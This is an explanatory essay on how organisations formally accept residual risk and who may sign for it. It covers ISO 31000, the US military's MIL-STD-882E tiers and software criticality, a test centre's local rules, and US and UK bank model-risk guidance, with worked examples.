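# Formal acceptance of residual risk: what the record should contain and who may sign it

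## What does it mean to accept a residual risk formally?

Formal risk acceptance means that a named person signs a record of the decision to go ahead with something that is still dangerous to some degree. Armed forces, space agencies and banks use versions of it, and some require more senior people to sign for larger risks. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar decision when they release a model whose safeguards reduce a danger without removing it.

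### A saw with a guard

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes wood into it by hand. The blade is a hazard, a source of potential harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and on a table saw the harm can easily be a lost finger. Probability is how likely the harm is over a stated period or number of uses. Engineers combine the two into a risk level, often a word such as High or Low. The manufacturer cannot remove the blade and still have a saw, so it adds safeguards to lower the risk, such as a hinged guard that covers the blade and lifts as the wood passes under it.

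Residual risk is the risk that remains with the chosen safeguards in place. A blade guard, for example, makes it less likely that a hand will touch the blade, but it does almost nothing to reduce the severity of an injury, since a hand that gets past the guard meets the same blade. Some cuts can't be made with the guard on, so operators take it off, and a few never put it back.

Suppose the bare saw would cause five serious hand injuries a year for every 10,000 saws in use, and the guarded saw 0.8. With 50,000 saws in workshops, the guard reduces the expected number of injuries from 25 a year to four. A brake that stops the blade on contact with skin would prevent more injuries, but it would raise the price, which might put off half the customers. Someone has to decide whether to sell the saw with the guard alone. If that person is entitled to make the decision and knows about the four expected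 injuries, then deciding to sell is a risk acceptance, and the person is the acceptance authority.

### What ISO 31000 recommends

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general guidance on such decisions as ISO 31000. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), consists of recommendations that apply to any type of risk in any organisation. A companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, published as ISO's *Risk management* (2022), defines the terms and replaces ISO Guide 73. India adopted the new vocabulary unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022).

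ISO defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. For the saw maker, a missed sales target is a risk in the same sense as an injured customer. Customers are stakeholders, whose views the organisation should consider, but ISO's definition of acceptance does not require the consent of the people who may get hurt.

ISO calls anything an organisation does about a risk "risk treatment" and lists seven options. The saw maker could drop the product, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood (the guard), change the consequences (the blade brake), share the risk through insurance, take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, or choose "retaining the risk by informed decision". Retaining a risk is therefore a deliberate treatment, as fitting a guard is. After choosing an option, the organisation carries it out, checks how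 well it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation repeats the process.

The vocabulary shared by ISO and the Bureau of Indian Standards defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. According to a note in the same vocabulary, residual risk "can contain unidentified risk", so a signature can cover less than the full risk people face. Suppose sawdust clouds a saw's guard and operators lean in closer to see the cut, which no engineer has thought of. The risk of injury is part of the saw's residual risk, but nobody can have made an informed decision about it.

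ISO recommends that decision makers know the nature and extent of the remaining risk, and that the organisation document it and keep it under review. The treatment plan should give the reasons for the chosen options and name the people accountable for approving the plan and carrying it out. Top management should assign authority, responsibility and accountability "at appropriate levels", and the organisation should work out who makes which types of decision, where and when.

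Top management should also identify risk owners, the individuals with the accountability and authority to manage risk. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 defined the term, as ISO's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows, but the definition is now in the separate vocabulary. ISO does not settle in either place whether a risk owner may also accept the risk. Retaining a risk is one form of treatment, so "authority to manage" might include authority to accept. But an organisation could equally give an engineer the job of improving the guard and have somebody else sign the acceptance.

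ISO 31000 does not tie levels of risk to ranks. Its phrase "appropriate levels" leaves each organisation to decide how senior a signatory must be. A saw maker could let a product manager accept every risk, or send every risk to the board, and claim to follow the standard either way, provided it had assigned the authority deliberately and told its staff. By contrast, the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, matches each risk level to a grade of official.

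According to ISO's *Risk management* project page, a third edition of ISO 31000 will replace the 2018 text, and ISO has a working group for the revision. ISO sent its members a committee draft on 7 January 2026 and had closed the comment period by 1 March. In June 2026 the project was still at that stage, and the 2018 edition was still current.

### Criterion, assessment, acceptance, release

People often use "we accepted the risk" for any of four different things. In the saw company they would look like this:

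- The acceptance criterion is a rule, set beforehand, about which risks are tolerable. The company's rule might be no more than one serious injury a year per 10,000 saws.
- The assessment is the work of finding out how large the risk is and comparing it with the rule. The engineers arrive at 0.8, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 2.
- The acceptance is the decision of an entitled person to proceed with that risk.
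- The release approval is the decision to put the saw on sale, which also depends on price, stock, patents and the season.

The engineers' best estimate of 0.8 passes the rule, but the top of their range, 2, fails it badly. At 2, the 50,000 saws would injure ten people a year. Someone has to judge whether the estimate is good enough to act on, because neither the rule nor more arithmetic on the same data can settle that.

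ISO's wording makes it easier to confuse an acceptable risk with an accepted one. Evaluation, the last step of an assessment, establishes whether a risk is "acceptable or tolerable", but ISO defines acceptance separately in its vocabulary. A risk can therefore be judged acceptable without anyone having accepted it. Other risks still fail the criterion after the organisation has run out of ways to reduce them. ISO recommends recording these risks and keeping them under ongoing review, but it does not specify who may let the activity continue in the meantime. This is the decision for which an organisation most needs a named authority.

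Criteria can also change. ISO describes them as "dynamic" and recommends amending them when necessary, which is sensible if injury data improve or the law changes. But if a saw maker raises its limit from one injury to two after seeing the engineers' range, it has in effect accepted a risk without anyone having to sign for it.

Release approval can also be confused with risk acceptance. An executive who approves a launch without having seen the residual risk has not accepted that risk. Acceptance can happen when no release is planned, as when a company's own staff test a prototype, or long after release, when a new hazard turns up in the field. A single release covers many risks, and accepting each one separately may not be enough. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), a directive that binds the agency's employees, states that a list of separate risks to a spacecraft's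 crew may be insufficient, and that some decisions need the total probability of losing the crew from all causes. By the same reasoning, a company could sign acceptances for twenty small risks and release a product whose combined risk nobody had looked at.

### Silent and signed acceptance

A company that ships the saw exposes its customers to the blade, whatever its records contain. If nobody decided whether the four injuries were acceptable, people sometimes call the result silent or implicit acceptance. Under ISO's definition, it hardly counts as acceptance, because nobody made an informed decision.

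With a signed acceptance, someone has to put the risk into words before anyone can sign for it, and the signatory has a chance to refuse. Later readers can find out what the company knew and who decided, and check whether the reasons still hold. When a risk is accepted silently, they tend to end up reconstructing the decision from old emails, in which each department believed that another had dealt with the matter.

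NASA requires a formal process that makes a single individual accountable for each acceptance decision, and it expressly rules out giving that accountability to a committee or group. The reason is presumably that each member of a group can assume the others have read the supporting documents. ISO's vocabulary is less strict, since it allows a risk owner to be a "person or entity".

Under NASA's rules, a unit can also accept a risk without managing it. Some units may buy launches as a finished service. They accept the launch risks as managed by the supplier and do not take over the active management themselves.

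A signature has limits of its own. It makes no saw safer, and it does not prove that the signatory understood the page.

### Why send larger risks to more senior people?

Authority tiers assign higher levels of risk to more senior acceptance authorities. NASA uses a loose form of this, in which a "Provider" does work for an "Acquirer" one level up and the two negotiate thresholds in advance. When the Provider can no longer manage a risk, the decision moves up, normally one level at a time. In NASA's example, a science module has a required mass of 50 kilograms, and the threshold could be a stated probability of exceeding that figure.

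Decisions are moved up partly because senior people see more of the consequences. The engineer responsible for the guard is looking at one saw, while a director may know that six other models use the same guard. NASA gives similar reasons for making decisions at agency level: a risk may affect several organisations, or a risk identified by one centre may turn out to threaten the whole agency.

The next reason, and probably the best one, is money. A project manager with no budget for a blade brake can only accept the risk, so the signature reflects a shortage of funds more than a decision. A director who can pay for the brake and declines to has chosen to accept the risk. NASA lists both a lack of resources and a lack of decision authority as grounds for passing a decision upwards.

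Tiers also matter for accountability. If the saw maims people, courts and customers will hold those who run the company responsible, and a tier makes some of those people look at the risk beforehand. NASA holds project managers accountable for acceptance decisions "commensurate with their delegated authority", so managers who control more may accept larger risks. Tiers also affect how teams behave, because few enjoy explaining a hazard to a director. A team can avoid that meeting by improving the guard, which is the rule's purpose, or by understating the risk so that it falls just under the threshold.

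Authority to accept risk can be divided by subject matter as well as by rank. At NASA, the directors of the research and flight centres answer for acceptance decisions about their centres' institutional activities, while specially appointed officials accept the risks of information systems. The usual objection to dividing authority by rank is that the most senior people know the least about the technical detail.

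The objection is a strong one because people shorten the message at each step up the hierarchy. The engineers may have written "0.8, perhaps as high as 2, if operators remove the guard for one cut in twenty". By the time this reaches the director, it may have become "low", and a director who accepts the risk on that basis is not making a well-informed decision.

Defenders of tiers reply that engineers estimate the risk, while directors decide whether the company should carry it. ISO partly supports this division by recommending that analysts document their assumptions, the limits of their methods and any differences of opinion, and communicate them to decision makers. An organisation can also require concurrence, the formal agreement of a second party such as a chief engineer, before the acceptance authority may sign.

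This answer works better when the doubt is about whether a risk is tolerable than when it is about the estimate of the risk. Table saws have decades of injury data, so it matters little that the director knows nothing about hinges. The director is as well placed as anyone in the company to judge whether four injuries a year are tolerable when a more expensive saw would cause fewer. With a new technology, the estimate itself may be unreliable, and a director who cannot tell a good estimate from a bad one adds little by signing it. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify and that this can be a problem where the consequences are severe. A tiered system sends those risks to the most senior signatories.

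## Who may accept which risk in the US military system?

The US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, specifies which office may accept each level of risk. Engineers rate a hazard as High, Serious, Medium or Low using the method in MIL-STD-882E, the department's system safety standard. The rating determines who must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard. A separate instruction on engineering lists the signatories, so the department can reorganise its offices, as it has been doing since November 2025, without changing the rating method.

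### The standard and its planned revision

The first MIL-STD-882, issued in July 1969, required a safety programme for everything the Department of Defense bought. In the standard's early years, engineers sorted hazards by severity. Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, traces the emphasis on risk acceptance to the June 1977 revision, which also introduced probability categories. Further revisions followed in 1984, 1993 and 2000. The fifth revision, MIL-STD-882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012).

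The department amended 882E on 27 September 2023. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), this Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm, added reducing such harm to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify, and updated some references and wording. Hales does not list any changes to the tables for rating risk or the rules for accepting it, so the 2012 text of those parts still applies.

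A full revision is taking longer. Under US policy, federal agencies should prefer outside standards to their own where practical, so a joint working group first looked for a replacement. It identified 31 candidates but found only one worth a full evaluation, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010, which it rejected in December 2022. Among the reasons Hales gives are that the standard had too little on who may accept a risk and did not require approval before exposing people to one.

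DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing standard. The Air Force will write a MIL-STD-882F if the group recommends it and the Defense Standardization Council approves. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, still listed Change 1 as the current version. Revisions tend to run late. In 2008 Smith expected the next one by mid-2009, but it came out in May 2012.

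### How engineers rate a hazard

Engineers first assign each hazard to one of the standard's four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms in that row.

| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
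| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Losing a finger to a table saw would probably count as a permanent partial disability, and so as Critical. The top category has no upper limit, so a fault that could kill one mechanic gets the same severity as one that could kill everyone on a ship or one that could wreck $10 million of unmanned equipment.

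Probability levels run from A to F: Frequent, Probable, Occasional, Remote, Improbable and Eliminated. The definitions are mostly verbal. Occasional, for example, means "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". The department prefers representative data on actual rates where they exist, and uses the verbal definitions otherwise. Level F is only for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can't lower a hazard to that level.

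An appendix to the standard translates the letters into numbers. The appendix is guidance, and programmes may define their own figures as long as they document them, although the mandatory text does say that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. With the appendix's figures added, the matrix that turns severity and probability into a risk level looks like this:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
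|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A programme may use a different matrix if that matrix derives from this one and has formal approval under the policy of the programme's service or agency.

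The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under this definition, unlike ISO's, a risk is acceptable only once someone entitled to accept it is willing to do so. No cell in the matrix means "forbidden", so the matrix is not an acceptance criterion in the usual sense. A programme with a High risk can still go ahead, but somebody more senior has to accept the risk.

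Before anyone accepts a risk, the programme has to try to lower it, and the standard ranks the ways to do this. The best is a design that removes the hazard. If that is not feasible, engineers look for a design change that makes the accident less severe or less likely, then for an engineered feature or device, such as the guard on a saw, and then for a warning device. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the department advises against relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. The programme must also check by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection that its measures work.

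The target is the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A manager who is short of money can stop reducing risk early and still comply, so it matters who has to approve the risk that remains.

### Three tiers of signatory

The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), also known as DoD Instruction 5000.88, names the acceptance authorities:

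- The Component Acquisition Executive accepts High risks. This is the head of acquisition for a military service or defence agency, and in the Air Force it is an assistant secretary. The Defense Acquisition Executive, who has the equivalent job for the whole department, may also sign.
- An official at the level of a Program Executive Officer, who oversees a portfolio of programmes, accepts Serious risks.
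- The Program Manager, who runs a single programme, accepts Medium and Low risks.

When several services share a programme, the signatories come from the lead service or agency. Programme reviews and decisions to put a system into use must cover the status of every High and Serious risk, so those who approve the next stage should at least know about these risks.

The 2012 standard could easily send readers to the wrong place for this list, because it refers them to Instruction 5000.02, which the department broke up from 2020 onwards. According to a table in the new 5000.02, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), the systems engineering rules moved to 5000.88. As amended in 2022, the new 5000.02 still told Program Managers to determine, in consultation with the user representative, which safety risks "can be accepted". Read alone, that sentence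 might suggest that the manager could accept them all.

Change 1 to the standard replaced the outdated reference with a general citation of the "DoDI 5000 series". The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a second change to 5000.02 on 8 April 2026. As of June 2026, it had no entry for 5000.88 after November 2020, so 5000.88 still appears to be the instruction that sets the signatories.

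The tiers are older than the instruction. A briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, already matched High, Serious and Low risks to the same three offices (NDIA, 2005). Another briefing (NDIA, 2014) quotes the list from the interim instruction of November 2013, which matches the 2020 list almost word for word.

The middle office, that of the Program Executive Officer, is changing. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that program executive offices would become portfolio acquisition executives, with a direct chain of authority from the Program Manager to the new executive (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force gave all its Program Executive Officers the new title on 4 July 2026. According to *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026),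 a notice from AFACPO, an Air Force acquisition office, the office's process guide treats the two titles as synonyms until the relevant policies are updated. On that reading, the new executives sign for Serious risks.

Instruction 5000.88 is harder to apply to the Army, which has added a layer of capability executives under one of its portfolio executives, as *Portfolio Acquisition Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)* (Kienzle, 2026) describes. The instruction's phrase "program executive officer-level" could plausibly mean either position. The Army needs to settle which, because the two are at different ranks and the capability executive works for the portfolio executive.

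The U.S. Navy describes its new signatories, the portfolio executives, as having broader scope and authority than the officers they replace. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises such executives the authority to move money and adjust a system's features. They could then pay for a safer design instead of accepting the risk. But the same strategy also gives the acquisition system a "mandate to accept more risk". This mandate concerns acquisition as a whole and does not mention safety hazards, but the people who receive it will also sign for Serious ones.

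### Acceptance comes before exposure

The signature has to come before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. For a new aircraft that means before the first test flight, probably years before the aircraft enters service. The department treats a test, a demonstration and the delivery of a system to its users as separate events, each with its own risk. The standard defines event risk as the risk that applies to a specified configuration of hardware and software during an event. One aircraft may therefore need many acceptances. The NDIA briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) worked through separate scenarios for tests, for delivery and for the period after delivery.

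A user representative must formally concur before the acceptance authority can accept a High or Serious risk. For the delivery of a system, the representative is a command or agency that the department has formally designated to represent the users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk. The representative must be at peer level with the acceptance authority, which stops an executive from getting agreement from a junior officer who is in no position to refuse.

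Requiring the user representative's formal agreement brings in someone whose interests differ from those of the Program Executive Officer, who answers for cost and schedule. The users' command loses its own people if the risk was worse than stated, but it also wants the weapon, sometimes enough to accept a risk that the engineers dislike. Medium and Low risks can be accepted without the representative's formal agreement, though the representative still takes part in the process.

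This concurrence comes from a command, so it does not amount to consent from the pilots and mechanics who will use the equipment. A test might also endanger members of the public who live near the range, and the mandatory parts of the standard appoint nobody to agree or object on their behalf. Change 1 gave designers more reason to consider civilians, but Hales lists no amendment that adds a representative for them.

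The standard's definition of the user representative is also slightly out of date. For deliveries, it relies on a designation made in the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the department's process for deciding what the forces need. According to DAU's log, the department replaced that process in January 2026. The new process can presumably designate user representatives too.

A risk may have to be accepted again during the life of the system. The programme office has to track accident data and changes in hardware, software, users and missions. If it discovers a new hazard, or finds that a known one is riskier than it had thought, somebody must accept the new or revised risk. One passage of the standard also requires this when a risk turns out to be lower, but the passage on managing a system in service mentions only higher risks. If accident reports show that a risk rated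 Medium is Serious, the Program Manager's earlier signature is no longer enough, and the executive has to sign with the users' concurrence.

### Two in a million, half in a million

Suppose a valve in a fighter's oxygen system can stick and kill the pilot. The hazard is Catastrophic. The engineers put the probability at 2 in a million, which is Remote on the appendix's scale, so the risk is Serious. An official at Program Executive Officer level must accept it, and a user representative of similar rank must concur.

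The engineers then fit a better valve, and their new estimate is 0.5 in a million. The probability is now Improbable and the risk Medium, so the Program Manager can sign for it without formal concurrence from the users. A stuck valve would still kill the pilot, so the severity has not changed, but the signature has dropped a tier because the tiers follow the risk level.

A heavy hatch that keeps straining mechanics' backs, so that they miss a few days' work, is a Marginal hazard, but its Frequent occurrence makes the risk Serious. The executive therefore has to sign for the hatch, while the Program Manager signs for the valve. A scheme based on severity alone would reverse these assignments.

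There is a sensible case for the department's use of probability as well as severity to set the tier. Weapons, aircraft and ships contain many things that could kill someone, and if severity alone set the tier, the Component Acquisition Executive would have to sign for a large share of them. An official with hundreds of remote hazards to approve would soon be signing without reading. Including probability reserves senior signatories' time for hazards that have some real chance of killing someone.

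The drawback is that the choice of signatory depends on the probability estimate, which is weaker than the severity estimate. Almost anyone can see that losing oxygen at altitude could be fatal, but it is far harder to tell whether the probability is 2 in a million or 0.5 in a million. Even with no failures, it takes about three million trials to be 95% confident that a probability is below one in a million, and no fighter programme will test a valve that often under realistic conditions. The engineers will rely on a model, data from similar valves, or judgement. If their estimate ranges from 0.1 to 3 in a million, it spans the one-in-a-million threshold, and the mandatory sections contain no rule about which end to use.

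The bands are also uneven. The Remote band runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, so a hazard at 900 in a million gets the same signatory as the valve at 2 in a million, although it is 450 times as likely to kill someone. Yet reducing the valve's probability by a factor of four, from 2 to 0.5 in a million, changes the signatory.

The unit of exposure can matter more than any of this. The appendix allows a programme to count accidents in units such as flight hours, missile firings, miles, years of service or the life of one item. If the improved valve's 0.5 in a million is a rate per flight hour, and each aircraft flies 8,000 hours before it retires, the probability over the life of one aircraft is about 0.004. That probability is Occasional and makes the risk High, so the Component Acquisition Executive would have to accept it, whereas the Program Manager could accept the risk on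 the hourly figure. Over the life of a fleet of 500 aircraft, the expected loss would be two pilots. Although the appendix permits either figure, the lifetime one seems more natural because the verbal definitions refer to "the life of an item".

Who accepts a risk also depends on how the engineers divide up the hazards. One hazard with a probability of 2 in a million is Serious. If the programme records it as four hazards with different causes, at 0.5 in a million each, it has four Medium risks and the executive sees none of them. NASA's warning about lists of separate risks applies here, since under the mandatory sections of the standard hazards are rated one at a time and nobody is required to add up the risks.

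None of this requires bad faith, but the lead systems engineer, who documents the acceptances, works for the Program Manager, as do most of the people who would produce the estimate. If the estimate is just under one in a million, the Program Manager, who is responsible for the budget and schedule, also has the authority to accept the risk. Evidence on whether programmes take advantage of this has to come from the audits and accident reports.

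### Software gets a different treatment

The department does not estimate a probability of failure for each piece of software. In the standard's words, such an estimate is "difficult at best" and "cannot be based on historical data", because programmers usually write software for one application. Estimates for AI models have the same problem. Instead, engineers combine severity with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

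Software has one of five levels of control. At level 1 it acts autonomously, and nothing can reliably intervene to prevent an accident. At level 2 an independent safety mechanism, or an operator following a set procedure, has time to intervene. At level 3 the software needs someone or something else to complete its command, and has redundant protection against faults. At level 4 it supplies information for an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident. At level 5 it has no effect on safety.

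The software's control level and the severity of the possible harm together give a criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing the programme has to do. If software regulates the fighter's oxygen supply by itself, with no backup and no time for the pilot to react, its control level is 1 and the possible harm is Catastrophic. Its index is therefore 1, the most demanding, and the programme has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it may leave out the code analysis, and at index 4 it needs only the safety tests.

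If the programme skips any of the work for an index of 1, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The Program Manager then chooses whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment for the Component Acquisition Executive, who decides whether to accept a High risk. If work is incomplete at index 2, the contribution is recorded as Serious, at index 3 as Medium and at index 4 as Low.

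Missing evidence about software therefore moves the decision to a higher authority. With the oxygen valve, sparse data could still produce an estimate below one in a million, and so a Medium rating. For software that could kill the pilot unaided, the risk stays at High or above until somebody has done the analysis. I think this is the better default for any hazard whose probability nobody can measure, although the programme can complete every task on the list and still miss the fault. The results of those tasks then go back into the ordinary risk process, where the engineers assign a level with the help of some non-binding guidance.

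### A commander who signs for High risks

Local organisations can change the signatories considerably. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex tests aircraft, missile and space systems for the Air Force in ground facilities such as wind tunnels. Its supplement to the service's safety rules, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), dates from 1 May 2026 and sets the following tiers:

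| Level in MIL-STD-882E | Signatory under Instruction 5000.88 | Arnold's name for the level | Signatory at Arnold | Review at Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive | High | Commander of the complex | Every year |
| Serious | Program Executive Officer level | Medium | Group or division commander or director | Every two years |
| Medium and Low | Program Manager | Low | Squadron commander or director | Every three years |

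The commander can accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside the complex. The safety offices of the Air Force Test Center and Air Force Materiel Command, the two headquarters above Arnold, receive notice within five working days after the acceptance and can still object, although the test may already be over.

The arrangement probably suits a place that runs test facilities every day. The official list of signatories fits a weapon in development, with a Program Manager and a chain of acquisition executives, better than it fits a wind tunnel that has been running for decades. The commander controls the facility and can close it. But the arrangement largely removes the concurrence of a separate users' command. If the people at risk work at Arnold, the command responsible for their safety also accepts the risk.

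A "Medium" risk at Arnold is a Serious one in the standard, and would normally go to an executive with a whole portfolio. An outsider who doesn't know this might think a group commander's signature on a Medium risk is more senior than necessary, because elsewhere a Program Manager could sign for a Medium risk.

Arnold is otherwise stricter than the standard. It requires review at fixed intervals even if nothing has changed, and fresh acceptance after any modification to the system or change to the safety plan. It treats a Serious software risk as High, so it goes to the commander. Each analysis must state the period of exposure, because Arnold considers a probability "without meaning" otherwise. This removes some of the ambiguity in the valve example, although the analyst can still choose between hours, events and years of service.

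Arnold also limits how far a programme can lower a risk rating by relying on people to avoid mistakes. Its supplement puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. If a major safeguard depends on someone acting correctly, the analyst may not rate the accident as less likely than level C, Occasional. On the standard's matrix, a potentially fatal hazard at that level is High, so adding a checklist could not lower the risk enough for a Program Manager to accept it.

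## How do banks decide who may approve a risky model?

Banks rank their models by importance and complexity, and people who did not build a model check it before anyone approves it. Regulators in the US and the UK recommend both practices. They do not require a more senior person to approve a more important model, so each bank decides whether to require that.

Banks use models, most of which are statistical calculations, to price loans, value investments and work out how much capital (the bank's own money, which absorbs losses) they need. Model risk is the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused.

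Suppose a credit-scoring model predicts that 2% of a group of small businesses will default within a year, and the bank loses half the value of each defaulted loan. On $200 million of loans, it expects to lose $2 million. It charges borrowers $4 million more than its own funding costs, so it expects to make $2 million. If 6% default instead, the bank loses $6 million on the loans and $2 million overall. The prediction may have been wrong because the developers made an error, such as using data only from good years, or because a manager took a sound model of salaried borrowers and applied it to small businesses.

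No amount of checking can eliminate a model's risk, so whoever approves the model accepts the residual risk. Bank regulators usually just call this approving the model.

### The US guidance and its replacement

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the main US text for 15 years but is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2011-12.

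In October 2025 the OCC loosened the regime slightly by telling community banks, in *Model Risk Management* (2025), that they could decide how, and how often, to validate their models in line with their risks. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC published the same guidance with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

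The new guidance is much less strict. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model would presumably have to show that it endangers the bank.

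The agencies also narrowed the definitions of a model and of model risk. A model must now be "complex", which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Model risk now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition also included damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a note added to its old covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Under the new definition, a model's wrongful rejection of a good borrower counts only to the extent that the bank loses money.

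The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine-learning models. Banks have to rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. The OCC announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, so they may later write more specific guidance.

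### Tiers and a named manager in the UK

*Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) is a statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) made a small amendment in April 2026 to SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk management. Firms do not have to meet the statement's expectations to get permission to use internal models for calculating regulatory capital, but firms that have this permission should now assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 too. The amendment did not change the rules on ranking and approving models.

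The PRA expects a firm to put every model in a tier, based on two ratings:

- Materiality covers the size of what depends on the model, such as the value of a loan book or the number of customers, and how much the model's purpose matters to the firm's decisions and solvency.
- Complexity covers the data, the method and how widely the firm uses the model. For newer techniques it can also include how hard the model is to explain.

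The firm decides how many tiers to have and how to combine the ratings. Validators, the staff who check models independently, must reassess each model's tier, and someone must periodically review the tiering method. The tier determines how deeply and how often validators examine a model.

A firm must also make at least one named senior manager responsible overall for managing model risk, and write that duty into the manager's formal statement of responsibilities. This should be the most senior individual responsible for the risks from the firm's models. The manager answers for policies, staffing and independent validation, but doesn't have to approve individual models. The PRA therefore wants a named person accountable for the system that produces the decisions, unlike NASA, which makes one person accountable for each acceptance decision.

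The texts differ most on these points:

| | US guidance of 2011 (withdrawn) | US guidance of 2026 | UK statement SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators' independence | Generally no role in development or use | Enough "to maintain objectivity" | Separate reporting lines from developers and owners |
| Serious flaws | Forbid or tightly limit use until fixed, and reject the model if the flaws are too severe | Consider whether to correct or rebuild the model | Consider limits, including a ban on some uses |
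| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model | Frequency follows the tier |
| Use before validation | Temporary, with a deadline and limits | Possible in urgent cases, with suitable controls | Temporary, with senior managers' support if the model is material |
| Approver's rank | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but the firm must define who approves |

The UK statement, SS1/23, does not exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it could plausibly cover a system that summarizes a loan application. In October 2025, the PRA held two meetings with 21 firms on how to apply the statement to AI and machine learning (PRA, 2025).

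### One mortgage model from start to finish

Suppose a large UK bank wants a model to predict which mortgages will default within a year. The model will cover £20 billion of loans, and the bank will use the predictions to calculate how much capital it needs. The head of mortgages is the model owner, the person accountable for the model's development and use.

The developers write down the model's purpose, choose the data, and test the model against past defaults and hypothetical downturns. They also set its operating boundaries, the range of conditions in which they expect it to work. Their data come from years when unemployment stayed between 4% and 8%, so they record as a limitation that a prediction for 10% unemployment would be a guess. The owner proposes the top tier because so much money depends on the model and the method is complicated.

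The validators report to a different manager from the developers and have no stake in whether the bank approves the model. They confirm the tier, check that the data resemble the bank's actual borrowers and repeat the calculations. Then they test the model on loans that the developers had not used. It predicted that 1% of self-employed borrowers would default, but 1.8% did. The bank has £3 billion of mortgages with these borrowers, so the model would underestimate defaults by about £24 million in a typical year.

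The validators report the problem and make a recommendation, but they don't take the decision. Under SS1/23 this belongs to a model approval authority, which can be a committee or an individual. At this bank it is a committee under the chief risk officer. The committee could refuse the model or send it back. It approves it for nine months instead, on these conditions:

- The bank raises the predicted default rate for self-employed borrowers to 1.8%.
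- Lending staff do not use the model for self-employed applicants who want to borrow more than 80% of a property's value.
- The owner compares predicted and actual defaults every month.
- The developers rebuild the part of the model that deals with self-employed borrowers, and the validators check it before the nine months are up.

The higher default rate is a post-model adjustment, the PRA's term for a correction to a model's results based on evidence or judgement that the model doesn't reflect. For an important model, senior management should support the adjustment and "the appropriate level of authority" should approve it. Reports to decision makers should show the results with and without it. A director can then see that the model alone predicts £30 million of defaults among the self-employed, but the bank is planning for £54 million.

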